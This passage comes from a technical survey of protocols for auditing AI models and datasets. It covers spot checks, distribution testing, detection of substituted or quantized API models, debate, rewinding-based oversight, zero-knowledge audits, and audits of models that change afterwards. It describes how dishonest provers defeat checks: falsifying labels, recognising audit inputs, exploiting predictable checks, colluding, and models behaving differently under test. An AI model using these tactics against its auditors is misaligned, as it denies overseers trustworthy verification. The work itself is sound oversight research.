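With the same g and δ as before, ten criteria need 19,173 inputs, compared with 11,805 for one. The owner runs the model once on each input, although each criterion may require a separate judgement of the output. Any number of auditors can then check the results, each using on the order of 1/g evaluations. They must still choose secretly which inputs to re-check, because the owner also knows the lottery result. With real inputs, auditors could share the work only if they all trusted whoever collected the sample.

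The certificate covers only the inputs that the generator produces. If the probability of any set of inputs differs by at most τ between the generator and real use, then a rate measured on generated inputs is within τ of the rate in real use. With τ at five percentage points, a system correctly certified at 2% harmful outputs could produce 7% in real use, a difference the audit was supposed to detect. The protocols don't measure τ, and measuring it may require many real samples.

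Errors can be larger for claims about small groups. If a group makes up a share β of the generated inputs, the error in a rate within that group can be as large as 2τ/(β − τ). For a group of 10% and a τ of one percentage point, this is 22 percentage points. Synthetic data also tends to represent minorities poorly, so τ may be least reliable for small groups, where the error is most sensitive to it.

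### What the verifier must be able to do itself

All these results assume that the model, the generator and the rule stay fixed, so a new version of any of them needs a new certificate. The results also assume that the owner and the verifier judge the same output the same way. If they disagree about borderline cases, an honest owner can fail a re-check.

The verifier must also be able to run the real model on the inputs it re-checks. In the spot check, the owner has the list of 1,000 inputs and knows which of its labels are false. If the verifier's requests go through the owner's servers, the owner can recognise the inputs and return a harmless answer to each one it falsely labelled "harmless". All 59 re-checks would then agree with the labels, and the verifier would accept the claim of 2%.

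## What does verification cost when the object can only be sampled?

A language model usually answers the same prompt differently each time. The verifier receives one response, drawn at random, and can't look up its probability. A stream of user records poses the same problem, because the verifier has to take whatever arrives. In both cases the hidden object is a probability distribution, and a claim about it may concern outcomes the verifier never sees.

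The usual distance between two distributions P and Q is the total variation distance,

d(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of outcome i. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event.

### Counting repeats

Suppose a company supplies conversations for an audit and says it picks the user for each one uniformly at random from a million users. In fact, it has excluded the half most likely to have complained. The verifier sees each user's ID number but doesn't know who complained. The real distribution is at distance 1/2 from the claimed one, but no single sample can reveal this, because every ID the verifier sees could also appear if the claim were true.

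The verifier can look for pairs of samples that come from the same user. Any given pair matches with probability one in a million if the company's claim is true, and one in 500,000 if the company has excluded half of the users. A set of 2,000 samples contains almost two million pairs, so the verifier expects about two matches if the claim is true and about four if half of the users are excluded. If it rejects the claim at three or more matches, it accepts a true claim about two times out of three and catches the exclusion about three times out of four.

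No test works with far fewer samples, for the same reason as with the duplicated records. If the company excluded a random half of its n users, the verifier can detect this only if a sample repeats, which happens among q samples with probability at most q(q − 1)/n. That probability must be at least 1/3, so a million users require at least 578 samples. With forty samples, the verifier could not certify such a claim about more than 4,680 users.

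Smaller deviations take more samples. Goldreich, Herman and Rothblum (2025), in *Interactive proof systems for FARNESS*, use the fact that two samples from a distribution ε-far from uniform match with probability at least (1 + 4ε²)/n. In m samples from a uniform distribution, the expected number of matching pairs is about m²/(2n), and chance moves it by about m/√(2n). A deviation of ε adds at least 2ε²m²/n, which outweighs chance once m is of order

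√n/ε².

For a million users and ε = 0.1, this comes to 100,000 samples, ignoring constants. This order is the best possible, according to Caro, Eisert and colleagues (2024) in *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing*. They add that a verifier with only b bits of memory needs at least order n/(bε²) samples, because it can't detect repeats of samples it no longer stores.

The same order of samples is enough to check a match with any known distribution. If the claim gives an outcome probability 3/n, the verifier replaces each occurrence with one of three labels chosen at random, and does the same for other outcomes in proportion to their claimed probabilities. The labels are uniformly distributed if the claim is true. If the distribution being compared against is also unknown and can only be sampled, the verifier needs order n^(2/3) samples to tell whether the two are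 the same.

Estimating the entropy of a distribution over up to n outcomes, or its support size (how many of those outcomes can actually occur), takes order n/log n samples. For n = 1 million, this is roughly 72,000, ignoring constants. The verifier has to infer how many outcomes it has missed from how often the others repeat, and very different distributions can produce almost the same pattern of repeats. Biswas, Bun and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*, note that tolerant testing of uniformity, which distinguishes distributions close to uniform from those far from it, takes just as many samples.

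### Distributions over text

These numbers become impractically large for text. If each of the 50 tokens in a response carried only one bit of randomness, a single prompt would have 2⁵⁰ equally likely responses. Checking that distribution would take on the order of 2²⁵ samples, or tens of millions.

Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, therefore weaken the requirement. Their test has to detect a difference between two distributions only if some yes/no rule from a fixed class holds with noticeably different probability under each. The test then needs on the order of d/ε² samples, however many outcomes there are, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of outcomes that its rules can split in every possible way.

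To check 1,000 fixed rules, such as "the response is a refusal", the verifier estimates how often each one holds and compares the result with the claimed distribution. With ε = 0.1, about 2,120 samples are enough for 95% confidence. Passing does not rule out differences that only other rules would reveal.

### Is the API serving the right model?

Customers who pay for a particular language model through an API see only the responses. The provider can save money by substituting a smaller model or a quantized one, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested ways to detect substitution when the verifier has its own copy of the claimed model.

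One test, by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, compares a set of responses from the API with a set from the verifier's copy. It measures the similarity k of two responses by counting the positions at which they have the same token. With x and x′ from the API and y and y′ from the copy, it calculates

E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E denotes an average. The result is near zero if the two models are the same. To see whether chance could explain a larger value, the verifier shuffles the responses between the two sets many times and recalculates.

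Cai and colleagues tested for model substitution using 25 Wikipedia prompts in several languages, responses of up to 50 tokens, and a threshold that allows 5% false alarms. When the provider replaced a model of seven or eight billion parameters with its 8-bit version, the test raised an alarm less than 20% of the time, and usually close to the 5% false-alarm rate. It did better on two models with 70 billion parameters, but only if the provider replaced most of the responses. When the provider replaced 20% of them, the test did no better than chance.

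Partial substitution is hard to detect because replacing a share s of the responses multiplies the distance between the distributions by s. A test that compares averages then needs about 1/s² times as many samples as it would for full substitution, or about 25 times as many when 20% of the responses are replaced.

Benchmarks have a similar problem. Llama-3-70B correctly answered 78.17% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its 8-bit version correctly answered 77.84%. Telling these rates apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction would take about 170,000 independent questions.

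An honest provider can also fail. Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and sent 100 prompts to several APIs and to their own copies of the models. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in software and hardware. Even an honest provider's output distribution therefore differs from that of the verifier's copy, and a sensitive enough test for identical distributions will reject every honest provider.

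*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that ranks each API response among responses from the verifier's own copy of the model. If the models match, every rank is equally likely, so the verifier can check whether responses are spread evenly over a small number of ranks instead of comparing distributions over an enormous number of possible texts. The test detected a 4-bit version of Gemma-2-9b more reliably than earlier tests did, including when the provider mixed the 4-bit model's responses with responses from the original.

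*API-TAIL* (2026) allows for honest differences in settings such as temperature, which controls how random the responses are. These settings change how probable the whole batch is under the claimed model, whereas a substitute model produces individual responses that remain atypical at any temperature. On 26 honest services, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 10% of responses from another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Looking for atypical responses has an advantage when substitution is rare. If the verifier could reliably recognise each atypical response, it would need only order 1/s samples, as in the search for medical records.

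### Probabilities and chosen prefixes

Some APIs also return the probability of each token. A verifier may need thousands of samples to estimate such a probability precisely, but these APIs return it with a single response. The verifier can then multiply the probabilities of successive tokens to get the probability of the whole response, which may be too small to estimate by sampling.

Cai and colleagues found the model's output probabilities to be the strongest software-based signal, sensitive enough to reveal quantization. However, the probabilities vary slightly with software and hardware, and the provider can withhold them. Four of the eleven providers they surveyed in March 2025 returned none. Running the model in a trusted execution environment would avoid these problems, but the provider has to agree to it. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using such an environment reduced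 throughput by less than 3%.

If the API lets the verifier write the start of a response, the verifier can restrict its samples to responses that begin that way. This is a form of conditional sampling, which means drawing only from a chosen set of outcomes. Suppose two responses have probabilities of one and three in a million. The verifier would need about 250,000 ordinary samples, on average, to see either one. If it can restrict the draw to these two, the likelier one comes up three times in four, and a few dozen draws are enough to estimate the ratio.

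A verifier that can sample from any chosen set of outcomes can test every property that doesn't depend on how outcomes are labeled, including support size and entropy, with a number of queries that grows only as a power of log n. Biswas and colleagues show that sampling only from pairs is much weaker and can require order n^(1/3) queries. Sampling from a pair reveals only the ratio of the two outcomes' probabilities. If a distribution is uniform over 1,000 or 30,000 outcomes, that ratio is one for every pair of those outcomes. With an untrusted owner's help, the number of queries needed again grows only as a power of log n. Neither result applies directly to a prefix, because a prefix restricts sampling to a set of a special form.

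### What an untrusted owner can add

Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur introduced interactive proofs for distributions in 2018. In their protocol, the owner sends the verifier the probability of each of the n possible outcomes. The verifier checks whether the described distribution has the claimed property, then uses on the order of √n/ε² samples to test whether it matches the real one. This works for any property, but the owner must send about n numbers.

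*How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) also reduces the communication to about √n/ε². The owner commits to its description with hashes, and the verifier asks for only the parts it needs. The protocol takes four messages and covers every property a computer can efficiently check from a full description. Like Kilian's method, it assumes that the owner can't break the hash function. For the entropy of a distribution over a million outcomes, the number of samples falls from on the order of 72,000 to on the order of 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε.

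The owner can't reduce the number of samples below √n when the claim is that the distribution is uniform, because the verifier can already work out everything an honest owner would say, as with the claim that a dataset contains no medical records.

Proving that data are not uniform noise takes much less work than proving that they are. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the verifier tosses a coin to decide whether to show the seller a real sample or a uniformly random outcome, and the seller has to say which it is. If the distribution is at distance 1/2 from uniform, a seller who knows the distribution can answer correctly 75% of the time. If it is uniform, any seller is right only half the time. Four rounds are enough if the verifier accepts at three or more correct answers. The seller must not have seen the samples before,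 or it could recognise them.

| Claim about distributions over n outcomes | Samples without help | Samples with an untrusted owner's help |
|---|---|---|
| It is uniform | √n | √n |
| It is far from uniform | √n | constant |
| Two distributions are the same | n^(2/3) | at least √n |
| Two distributions are far apart | n^(2/3) | constant |
| It has the stated entropy or support size | n/log n | √n |

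The table gives orders of magnitude for a fixed ε, without logarithmic factors.

In many of these protocols, the verifier sends its own samples to the owner, which is a problem if the samples are patient records. Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, study protocols that limit what the messages reveal about any one sample. They show that under a strict enough limit, a verifier in a two-message protocol does no better by basing its message on its samples than by sending random bits. For properties that don't depend on the names of outcomes, the best known protocol in which the verifier sends only random bits takes order n^(2/3) samples, instead of order √n without that restriction.

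The honest owner also needs data. Goldreich and colleagues give a way to prove that a distribution is far from uniform in which the verifier takes t samples and the owner takes about n/t, for fixed ε. Both numbers can be well below n. But they also report Herman and Rothblum's result that, for some natural properties, if the verifier takes far fewer samples than a tester would, the honest owner needs about as many as it would take to learn the whole distribution. Proving such a property can therefore take more data than testing it.

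### Is a trained model nearly the best of its class?

A company might claim that it has trained the most accurate credit model possible with a simple set of rules. Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff introduced PAC verification for such claims in 2021. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) For a class H of models, the verifier should accept a model h only if

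error(h) ≤ min error(h′) + ε,

where the minimum is over all models h′ in H. The verifier can estimate the error of h from order 1/ε² labelled samples. The harder part is checking that no other model in the class does much better.

Finding a model whose error is within ε of the best in its class, without help, takes order d/ε² samples, where d is the VC dimension of the class. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2026) proves that verifying such a model takes at least order √d/ε² samples. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, finding the model takes about four million samples and verifying it takes at least 40,000.

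*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2024) obtains larger savings when the inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits and a fixed function determines the labels. The owner can request the label of any input, while the verifier sees only random examples. The verifier needs a constant number of examples to find the parity that best predicts the labels, up to a small constant error. For models that depend on at most k of the n bits, it needs order 2ᵏ examples, regardless of n.

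The verifier makes up for its weaker access by asking the owner for labels. Couteau and colleagues explain that it arranges the questions so that it can check some of the answers against examples it already has. The owner doesn't know which answers the verifier can check, so it risks being caught whenever it lies.

Gur and colleagues also show that a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class if the honest owner has unlimited computing power. With uniformly random inputs, for example, the owner could send a table of all 2ⁿ labels. The verifier would spot-check the table, then search the class for the best model itself. They consider this version trivial, and most of their work requires the owner to be efficient.

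Caro and colleagues identify settings where the owner's help doesn't reduce the number of queries the verifier needs. Suppose the owner claims that the labels in a dataset are pure noise, and the verifier must reject if the parity of some subset of the n input bits determines them. The verifier may ask only for averages, such as how often a given rule predicts the label, and receives each one with a small error. Without help, the verifier needs a number of averages that grows exponentially with n. An owner with access to individual examples can't reduce that number, because the claim describes the distribution completely and a dishonest owner can therefore give the same answers as an honest one.

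If the owner claims instead that a parity determines the labels, it can name the parity, and the verifier can confirm the claim by computing one average. In Gur and colleagues' setting, the claim does not fix the labels of individual inputs, so the owner can supply information that the verifier does not have but can partly check.

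## Can a property that rests on judgement be verified with few questions?

No formula determines whether a passage gives misleading medical advice or whether a codebase implements the system described in a paper. To find out, a verifier has to consult a person, run an experiment or ask a model it trusts. Complexity theorists call such a source an oracle. It answers questions, but its workings can't be inspected. An oracle-aided computation is an ordinary procedure that may also consult an oracle. For example, a reviewer might ask a doctor about every passage in a collection and then count the replies.

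Suppose a company has trained a health chatbot on 10,000 passages, and its contract allows at most 500 of them to be misleading. The company claims the collection would pass a full review. A doctor could settle this by judging all 10,000 passages, but the verifier wants to pay for far fewer judgements and is willing to use the company's help without trusting it.

### Why the classical theorem does not apply

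For precisely defined claims, an untrusted prover can help a verifier a great deal. The best-known result is IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir published in 1992. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only as a power of the input's length, even if solving them takes exponential time. Shamir showed that these are exactly the problems for which a prover can convince a verifier that runs in polynomial time, a class called IP. His proof rewrites the computation as polynomials of low degree. Two different such polynomials disagree at almost every point, so a false claim about the computation will probably fail a check at a random point.

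A doctor's judgement has no known equation, so proof methods that work by rewriting equations can't be applied to it. A theorem about proofs relativizes if it stays true when the prover, the verifier and the computation can all consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle answers. IP = PSPACE does not relativize: Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, cite a 1994 proof that the equality fails for almost every oracle with random answers. According to Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute holds that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

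### When the verdict hinges on every answer

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan also prove that, for some computations that take t steps and consult a random oracle, any verifier must make at least order t queries. This holds even if the verifier exchanges many messages with the owner or assumes that the owner has limited computing power.

To see why, suppose the owner claims that an even number of the 10,000 passages are misleading, but the true number is odd and the doctor's answers follow no pattern. The owner picks a passage at random, pretends that the doctor gave the opposite answer about it, and otherwise acts as an honest owner would. If the doctor had given that answer, the claim would be true and the owner's messages would convince the verifier. The verifier can notice the difference only by asking about that passage, so, as with the single medical record, it needs at least a third of the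 judgements, or 3,334. Cryptography doesn't prevent this, because the dishonest owner does no more computation than an honest one.

A related theorem shows that some claims of the form "suitable evidence exists" require the owner to send at least on the order of t bits, even if the verifier may ask many more than t questions.

Real doctors are not random oracles, and a verifier that could predict most of their judgements might need fewer questions. But the theorem rules out any efficient method that works for every oracle, so a more efficient protocol has to assume something about the computation, the oracle or the parties.

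### Verdicts that survive some wrong answers

The contract's limit of 500 misleading passages is less fragile than a claim that the number is even. If 700 passages are misleading, changing a few judgements won't bring the count within the limit. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A wrong answer early in a review may change which questions come later, but those changes don't count towards ε.

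For robust computations, they give a protocol that combines hashes with random checks:

1. The owner carries out the whole review, lists every question with its answer, and sends the verifier a hash of the list.
2. The owner uses Kilian's method to prove that the list is consistent, meaning that with these answers the review would ask these questions and reach the claimed verdict.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε random positions in the list. The owner reveals those entries, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

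The proof in step 2 takes the listed answers as given, so it doesn't involve the oracle. With that proof in place, the owner can support a false verdict only by listing wrong answers. Robustness means that more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must then be wrong. With ε = 0.01, the 200 checks have about a 13% chance of missing every wrong answer, and 299 checks bring this below 5%.

In the example, a collection with 601 misleading passages fails the review even if 100 judgements are wrong, so the verifier can catch a false claim about the collection with 299 judgements. Working alone, the verifier would need more than 3,500 judgements to tell 601 misleading passages from 500 with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

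For a simple count, this is close to the spot check that Couteau and colleagues use for harmful outputs. Kilian's method makes a difference when the review is more complicated, for example when it asks whether a passage recommends a drug and, only if so, whether the dose is safe. The verifier doesn't have to receive all the answers or repeat the calculation. Chen and colleagues also give a version that replaces the cryptography with interactive proofs of proximity. It is secure even against owners with unlimited computing power, but the number of judgements grows with the number of stages at which questions depend on earlier answers.

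#### One query for a very regular oracle

A single query is enough, without any robustness, if the oracle's answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial O. The owner commits to a polynomial G whose value at i is the i-th question, and to a polynomial F that gives the answers in the same way. If every answer is right, then

F(z) = O(G(z)) for every z.

If even one answer is wrong, O(G(x)) and F(x) are different polynomials and disagree at almost every point. The verifier picks a random point u, the owner reveals G(u) and F(u), and the verifier uses one oracle query to check whether O(G(u)) equals F(u).

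However, G(u) usually doesn't correspond to a real question, because a doctor can't judge a point between two passages. A database is more suitable, since a standard formula extends it to such points. But each extended value can depend on every entry, so whoever answers the single query has to process the whole database.

### Are audit verdicts robust?

The claim "no passage is misleading" isn't robust when it is nearly true, because the owner can hide a single misleading passage with one false label. The contract's limit of 500 has the same weakness when the true number is just above it. The table shows how often 299 random checks would catch the owner.

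| Labels the owner must falsify | Misleading passages, if the limit is 500 | Misleading passages, if the limit is zero | Chance of catching the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 501 | 1 | 3% |
| 50 | 550 | 50 | 78% |
| 101 | 601 | 101 | 95% |
| 200 | 700 | 200 | 99.8% |

Because the verifier doesn't know which row applies, it can only conclude that the collection is probably within about 100 passages of the limit. Property testing requires the same weakening from "false" to "far from true".

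Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a verdict that changes with one answer doesn't mean much. They suggest that asking several people and taking the majority answer could make many tasks robust. This works for a single question. If 80 of 100 doctors find a passage sound, an owner who wants the opposite verdict has to falsify about 30 answers.

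Collecting several opinions on each passage doesn't work for "no passage is misleading". Suppose five doctors judge each passage and all five object to one of them. The owner can hide that passage by falsifying three of the 50,000 answers, or 0.006%, compared with 0.01% when one doctor judges each passage. The extra opinions reduce honest mistakes but make the lie slightly harder to find in a random check. Rowstron's audits include a property of the same form, that all cryptographic components are correct. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust.

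### Keeping the checks unpredictable

The hash in the protocol stops the owner from changing its list after it learns which entries the verifier wants to see. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) achieves this without cryptography when the prover is an AI model on a machine that the verifier controls. The verifier saves the model's state, asks for one entry, restores the saved state, and asks for the next. Restoring the state erases the model's memory of earlier questions, so it can't adapt its answers to them. The verifier still needs on the order of 1/ε oracle queries, but the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

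The researchers tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that takes six pixels of an image and predicts the digit, correctly 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on as many as 67 million six-pixel views of one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a particular digit. For every number of views tested, the verifier made a median of 74 to 80 queries, with an error probability of about one in a trillion.

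These verdicts were unusually robust because the researchers had selected images with clear majorities. A typical verdict held even when about 30% of the answers were wrong. For a verdict that holds only up to 1% wrong answers, the same formula gives 2,828 queries, more than a quarter of the 10,000 passages.

Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. A company that runs the model on its own servers could easily store such notes. Rewinding is therefore better suited to a verifier that has a copy of the model or can have it run in sealed hardware.

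Predictable checks are also a problem for certificates that other people verify later. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, describe a short proof that the owner updates as a computation continues, such as a long conversation in which a model consults outside sources. For robust computations, checking the proof takes order λ/ε oracle queries, where a larger λ gives a smaller chance of error. The verifier needs a secret key, which keeps the owner from knowing what answers the verifier will check.

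Suppose the selection were not secret, and a published rule determined which 300 of the 10,000 judgements every auditor would check. The owner could then assemble a collection in which those 300 passages are sound and the other 9,700 are misleading. Every auditor would accept the claim that most passages are sound, although only 3% are.

Goldwasser and Kalai turn this idea into a lower bound for a computation that asks Q questions and outputs the majority answer. No single-message proof of the output, however long, works if anyone can check it with a fixed procedure, the public setup data is much shorter than the input, and the check makes far fewer than Q queries. The theorem doesn't cover auditors who use their own randomness. For example, an owner could publish its whole list of labels, and each auditor could check random entries.

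### Two provers that compete

A company with 501 misleading passages would probably pass these random checks. But a rival who had read the passages could point to the one false label, and a single judgement would settle the dispute. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using this kind of competition to supervise AI systems. In their scheme, called debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge.

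Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give protocols in which an honest model wins whenever it defends a true claim or challenges a false one, even if its dishonest opponent has unlimited computing power. For a computation of T steps, the honest model's work is of order T log T, little more than the computation itself, and the verifier consults the oracle a fixed number of times, however large T is.

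The main example is a long legal contract written by a language model. Every passage has to be right because a misplaced comma can cost millions, but paying experts to read the whole contract each time would be too expensive. Instead, the two models predict how a person would judge each passage, and the human expert reads only a fixed number of sentences. The result holds relative to any oracle and does not require robustness.

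Debate needs one of the two models to be honest and able to win. Chen and colleagues object that the models may differ in ability or lack the incentive to oppose each other. A dishonest debater may also make an argument whose flaw is very hard to find (the obfuscated arguments problem). In an audit of hidden data, the challenger must also have access to the data, and a company that supplies both models can arrange for the challenger to overlook a false label.

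#### Comparing two models with one experiment

Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, make the same assumption to find out which of two opaque models is more accurate. They have in mind cases where each true answer is expensive to obtain. For example, checking a model's prediction of how proteins interact may require a laboratory to make and purify the proteins, then image them with an electron microscope.

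In the simplest protocol, the verifier draws random inputs and sends them to two provers. Each prover reports what both models output and what the true answers are. If the reports agree, they must be right, since one prover is honest. If they differ, the verifier runs an experiment to check one disputed value, then accepts the rest of the report from the prover who was right about it. The verifier never needs more than one experiment, however many inputs it uses.

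A random sample of inputs is unlikely to show which of two very accurate models is better. If one errs on one input in a million and the other on two, a few thousand inputs will rarely show any difference. Canetti and colleagues therefore let the provers help the verifier draw random inputs from those on which the models disagree, in a way a dishonest prover can't bias. When all inputs are equally likely and each answer is either right or wrong, the chosen model's error rate is, with high probability, at most 1 + ε times that of the better model. The verifier still needs the true answer for only one input. With a single prover, it would need it for almost every possible input.

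If the provers know nothing about the models in advance, the number of queries they make to reach this precision grows exponentially with the length of the input. The researchers prove that no general protocol avoids this growth. The simpler protocol avoids it by tolerating a fixed additional error.

Canetti and colleagues note that such protocols often seem to work when both provers act strategically but want opposite outcomes. The protocols offer no protection against provers who want the same outcome, because if both report the same false values, the verifier has no dispute to check.

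### Can the data stay hidden?

In the 299-check review protocol, the verifier reads 299 of the company's passages. The company would prefer a zero-knowledge proof, which would reveal none of them. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that some oracle-aided computations have no zero-knowledge proof, even if the verifier is allowed to do more work than the computation takes.

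The proof uses a table of test results. In the example, each row is a possible drug molecule, each column is a laboratory test, and an entry is 0 if the molecule passes the test. The owner claims that some molecule passes every test, and wants to prove this without revealing which one. Only the laboratory can supply an entry, and anyone who asks for one has to submit the molecule.

Suppose there are m tests and 2^m molecules, and all the results are independent coin tosses. In about 37% of such tables, no molecule passes every test. If none does, a dishonest owner can pick a random row, pretend that all its entries are 0, and follow the honest protocol. The verifier then sees exactly what it would see if the claim were true, unless it asks the laboratory about that row.

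To reject this owner reliably, the verifier must usually ask about the row in question. It must then also usually ask about that row when the owner is honest and the molecule is real. But the verifier has to know what a molecule is to ask about it, so a protocol that reliably catches liars also reveals the honest owner's secret.

The argument rules out even a weaker form of privacy, in which the verifier may learn something about the molecule but not its whole structure. Debate doesn't help either. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can pass it to the verifier. If only the defender knows it, the challenger and the verifier together are in the same position as a single verifier. The theorem relies on test results with no pattern and on questions that contain the secret, so it doesn't show that every audit must reveal its data.

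#### Oracles that sign their answers

The verifier in this argument can confirm an answer only by asking the oracle the same question. It would not need to ask if the oracle digitally signed each question together with its answer, using a secret key, because anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. Chiesa and colleagues show that, with such signatures and assuming secure hash functions, every oracle-aided computation has a zero-knowledge proof that the verifier can check quickly.

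In the passage example, the doctor judges all 10,000 passages and signs each judgement. The company then proves in zero knowledge that it holds a valid signature for every passage and that at most 500 of the signed judgements are "misleading". The verifier reads no passages and asks the doctor nothing. The method works equally well for a limit of zero, because the company can't change a judgement without forging a signature. The doctor still has to judge every passage, but any number of verifiers can rely on the same review. Goldwasser and Kalai show that signatures also make short public certificates possible. Anyone can check these without consulting the oracle, and the owner can update them as more answers arrive.

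The verifier now has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep its key secret. Chiesa and colleagues suggest that a physician could sign medical judgements and a laboratory its test results, while sealed hardware could sign the answers of a database or model. The signer sees every question, including any confidential data in it.

A signature also doesn't show that the company used the signed passages, so the company's proof must tie them to a hash of the real collection. The theory assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. If a doctor or a language model sometimes changes its answer, the company can resubmit a passage until it gets a favourable signature. The signer can prevent this by recording its past judgements, but the answerer in Rowstron's design keeps no memory between sessions.

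## What if the model behaves differently, or is changed, because of the audit?

A tester assumes that the hidden object is a fixed function, so a read at x returns f(x) no matter who asks or when. A dataset that its owner has committed to with hashes meets this assumption, but a model on a company's servers may not. The company can replace the model after the audit or falsify answers during it, and the model may respond differently when an input looks like a test. In each case, the verdict can be right about the answers the verifier received but wrong about the model that people use.

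### Changing the model after the audit

Suppose a lender passes a fairness audit and then switches to a more profitable model. The verifier could send the same applications again, so the lender can't contradict the answers it gave. But it can change its decision on any other application. Yan and Zhang study what an audit can guarantee in this case. Their verifier estimates the gap between two groups' approval rates and knows the class H of models the lender chooses from, such as all linear classifiers. The audit is ε-manipulation-proof if every model in H that agrees with the recorded answers has a gap within ε of the estimate.

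An estimate that is accurate during the audit can become wrong if the lender later changes the model, even if the lender keeps every decision the verifier saw. Suppose one group has 800 applicants, the lender refuses everyone in the other group, and H contains a model for every possible pattern of decisions about the 800. The verifier reads 400 of these decisions at random and finds that half are approvals, which gives the group's approval rate to within about five percentage points. The lender can then approve all of the remaining 400 applicants or none of them, so the true rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

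Random sampling works if H is small enough. For any one model, the probability that a random sample misjudges its gap by more than ε shrinks exponentially with the number of reads. With on the order of ln|H|/ε² reads, the sample is probably accurate to within ε for every model in H. If it is, any two models that agree on the whole sample have similar gaps. For a million possible models and ε = 0.05, a standard calculation gives about 14,600 reads per group at 95% confidence, compared with 3,500 if the lender can't change its model. For networks with a billion 8-bit weights, the same formula gives more than four trillion reads per group.

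A verifier that chooses its reads adaptively may need fewer. Yan and Zhang define the cost of a set V of models that are still possible as

Cost(V) = 0, if the gaps of the models in V differ by at most 2ε;

Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V[x, y]), otherwise,

where V[x, y] contains the models in V that give answer y on input x. This describes a game in which the verifier picks the most useful input and an opponent picks the answer that leaves the most work. When the remaining gaps are close enough together, the verifier reports the midpoint of their range. No deterministic audit can guarantee an error of at most ε with fewer than Cost(H) reads, and Cost(H) is at most of order ln|H|/ε². However, computing the cost is intractable, so Yan and Zhang also give a randomised method that is more practical and comes within logarithmic factors of it.

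Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, show that clever questions gain nothing when the class is rich enough. If H contains every possible pattern of decisions, the range of gaps that fit the recorded answers has width

2 − (s₁ + s₀),

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of the two groups that the verifier has read. The largest possible width is 2, because a gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Reading 10% of each group leaves a width of 1.8, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 95% of each group. The formula depends on how many members of each group the verifier reads but not on which ones, so no strategy beats random sampling. The same is true if the verifier doesn't know H, since it then can't rule out any pattern. The researchers extend the result to models that can fit arbitrary answers on a limited set of inputs and remain accurate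 elsewhere, as many large models can.

Godinot and colleagues also ran experiments on three datasets of 395 to 22,268 people, using 500 configurations of linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees. The verifier read a random 10% of each dataset. On two of the datasets, the most flexible models left a range of almost 2, so the audit ruled out almost nothing. The configurations that predicted best were mostly easy to audit, which is reassuring if a lender only wants the most accurate model. But in ten of the twelve combinations of dataset and model type, a dishonest lender could switch to the configuration that was hardest to audit and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. They conclude that regulators need more than the ability to query a model.

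### Updates that preserve the audited property

A lender that commits to its model's weights with a hash can't swap the model unnoticed, but it can't retrain it either. Ajarra and Basu (2026) make a similar objection to manipulation-proof audits in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*. They argue that the recorded answers may determine the model almost completely, which leaves no room for honest updates.

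In their alternative, the lender gives the verifier a random sample of its decisions and names the class of models it plans to move to. The verifier then looks for models in that class with the same fairness gap as the current one, and has to find one for a weak audit or all of them for a strong audit. If the class contains a finite number |F| of models, on the order of ln|F|/ε² samples are enough for a weak audit.

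For infinite classes, the number of samples depends on what Ajarra and Basu call the SP (statistical parity) dimension. It is a variant of the VC dimension that ignores differences between models that don't affect how they treat the groups. For example, a straight line can divide three suitably placed applicants into approvals and refusals in all eight possible ways. If two of the applicants belong to one group and the third to the other, the eight ways produce only five different gaps. A weak audit takes at least order d/ε² samples, where d is the SP dimension, and at most a logarithmic factor more.

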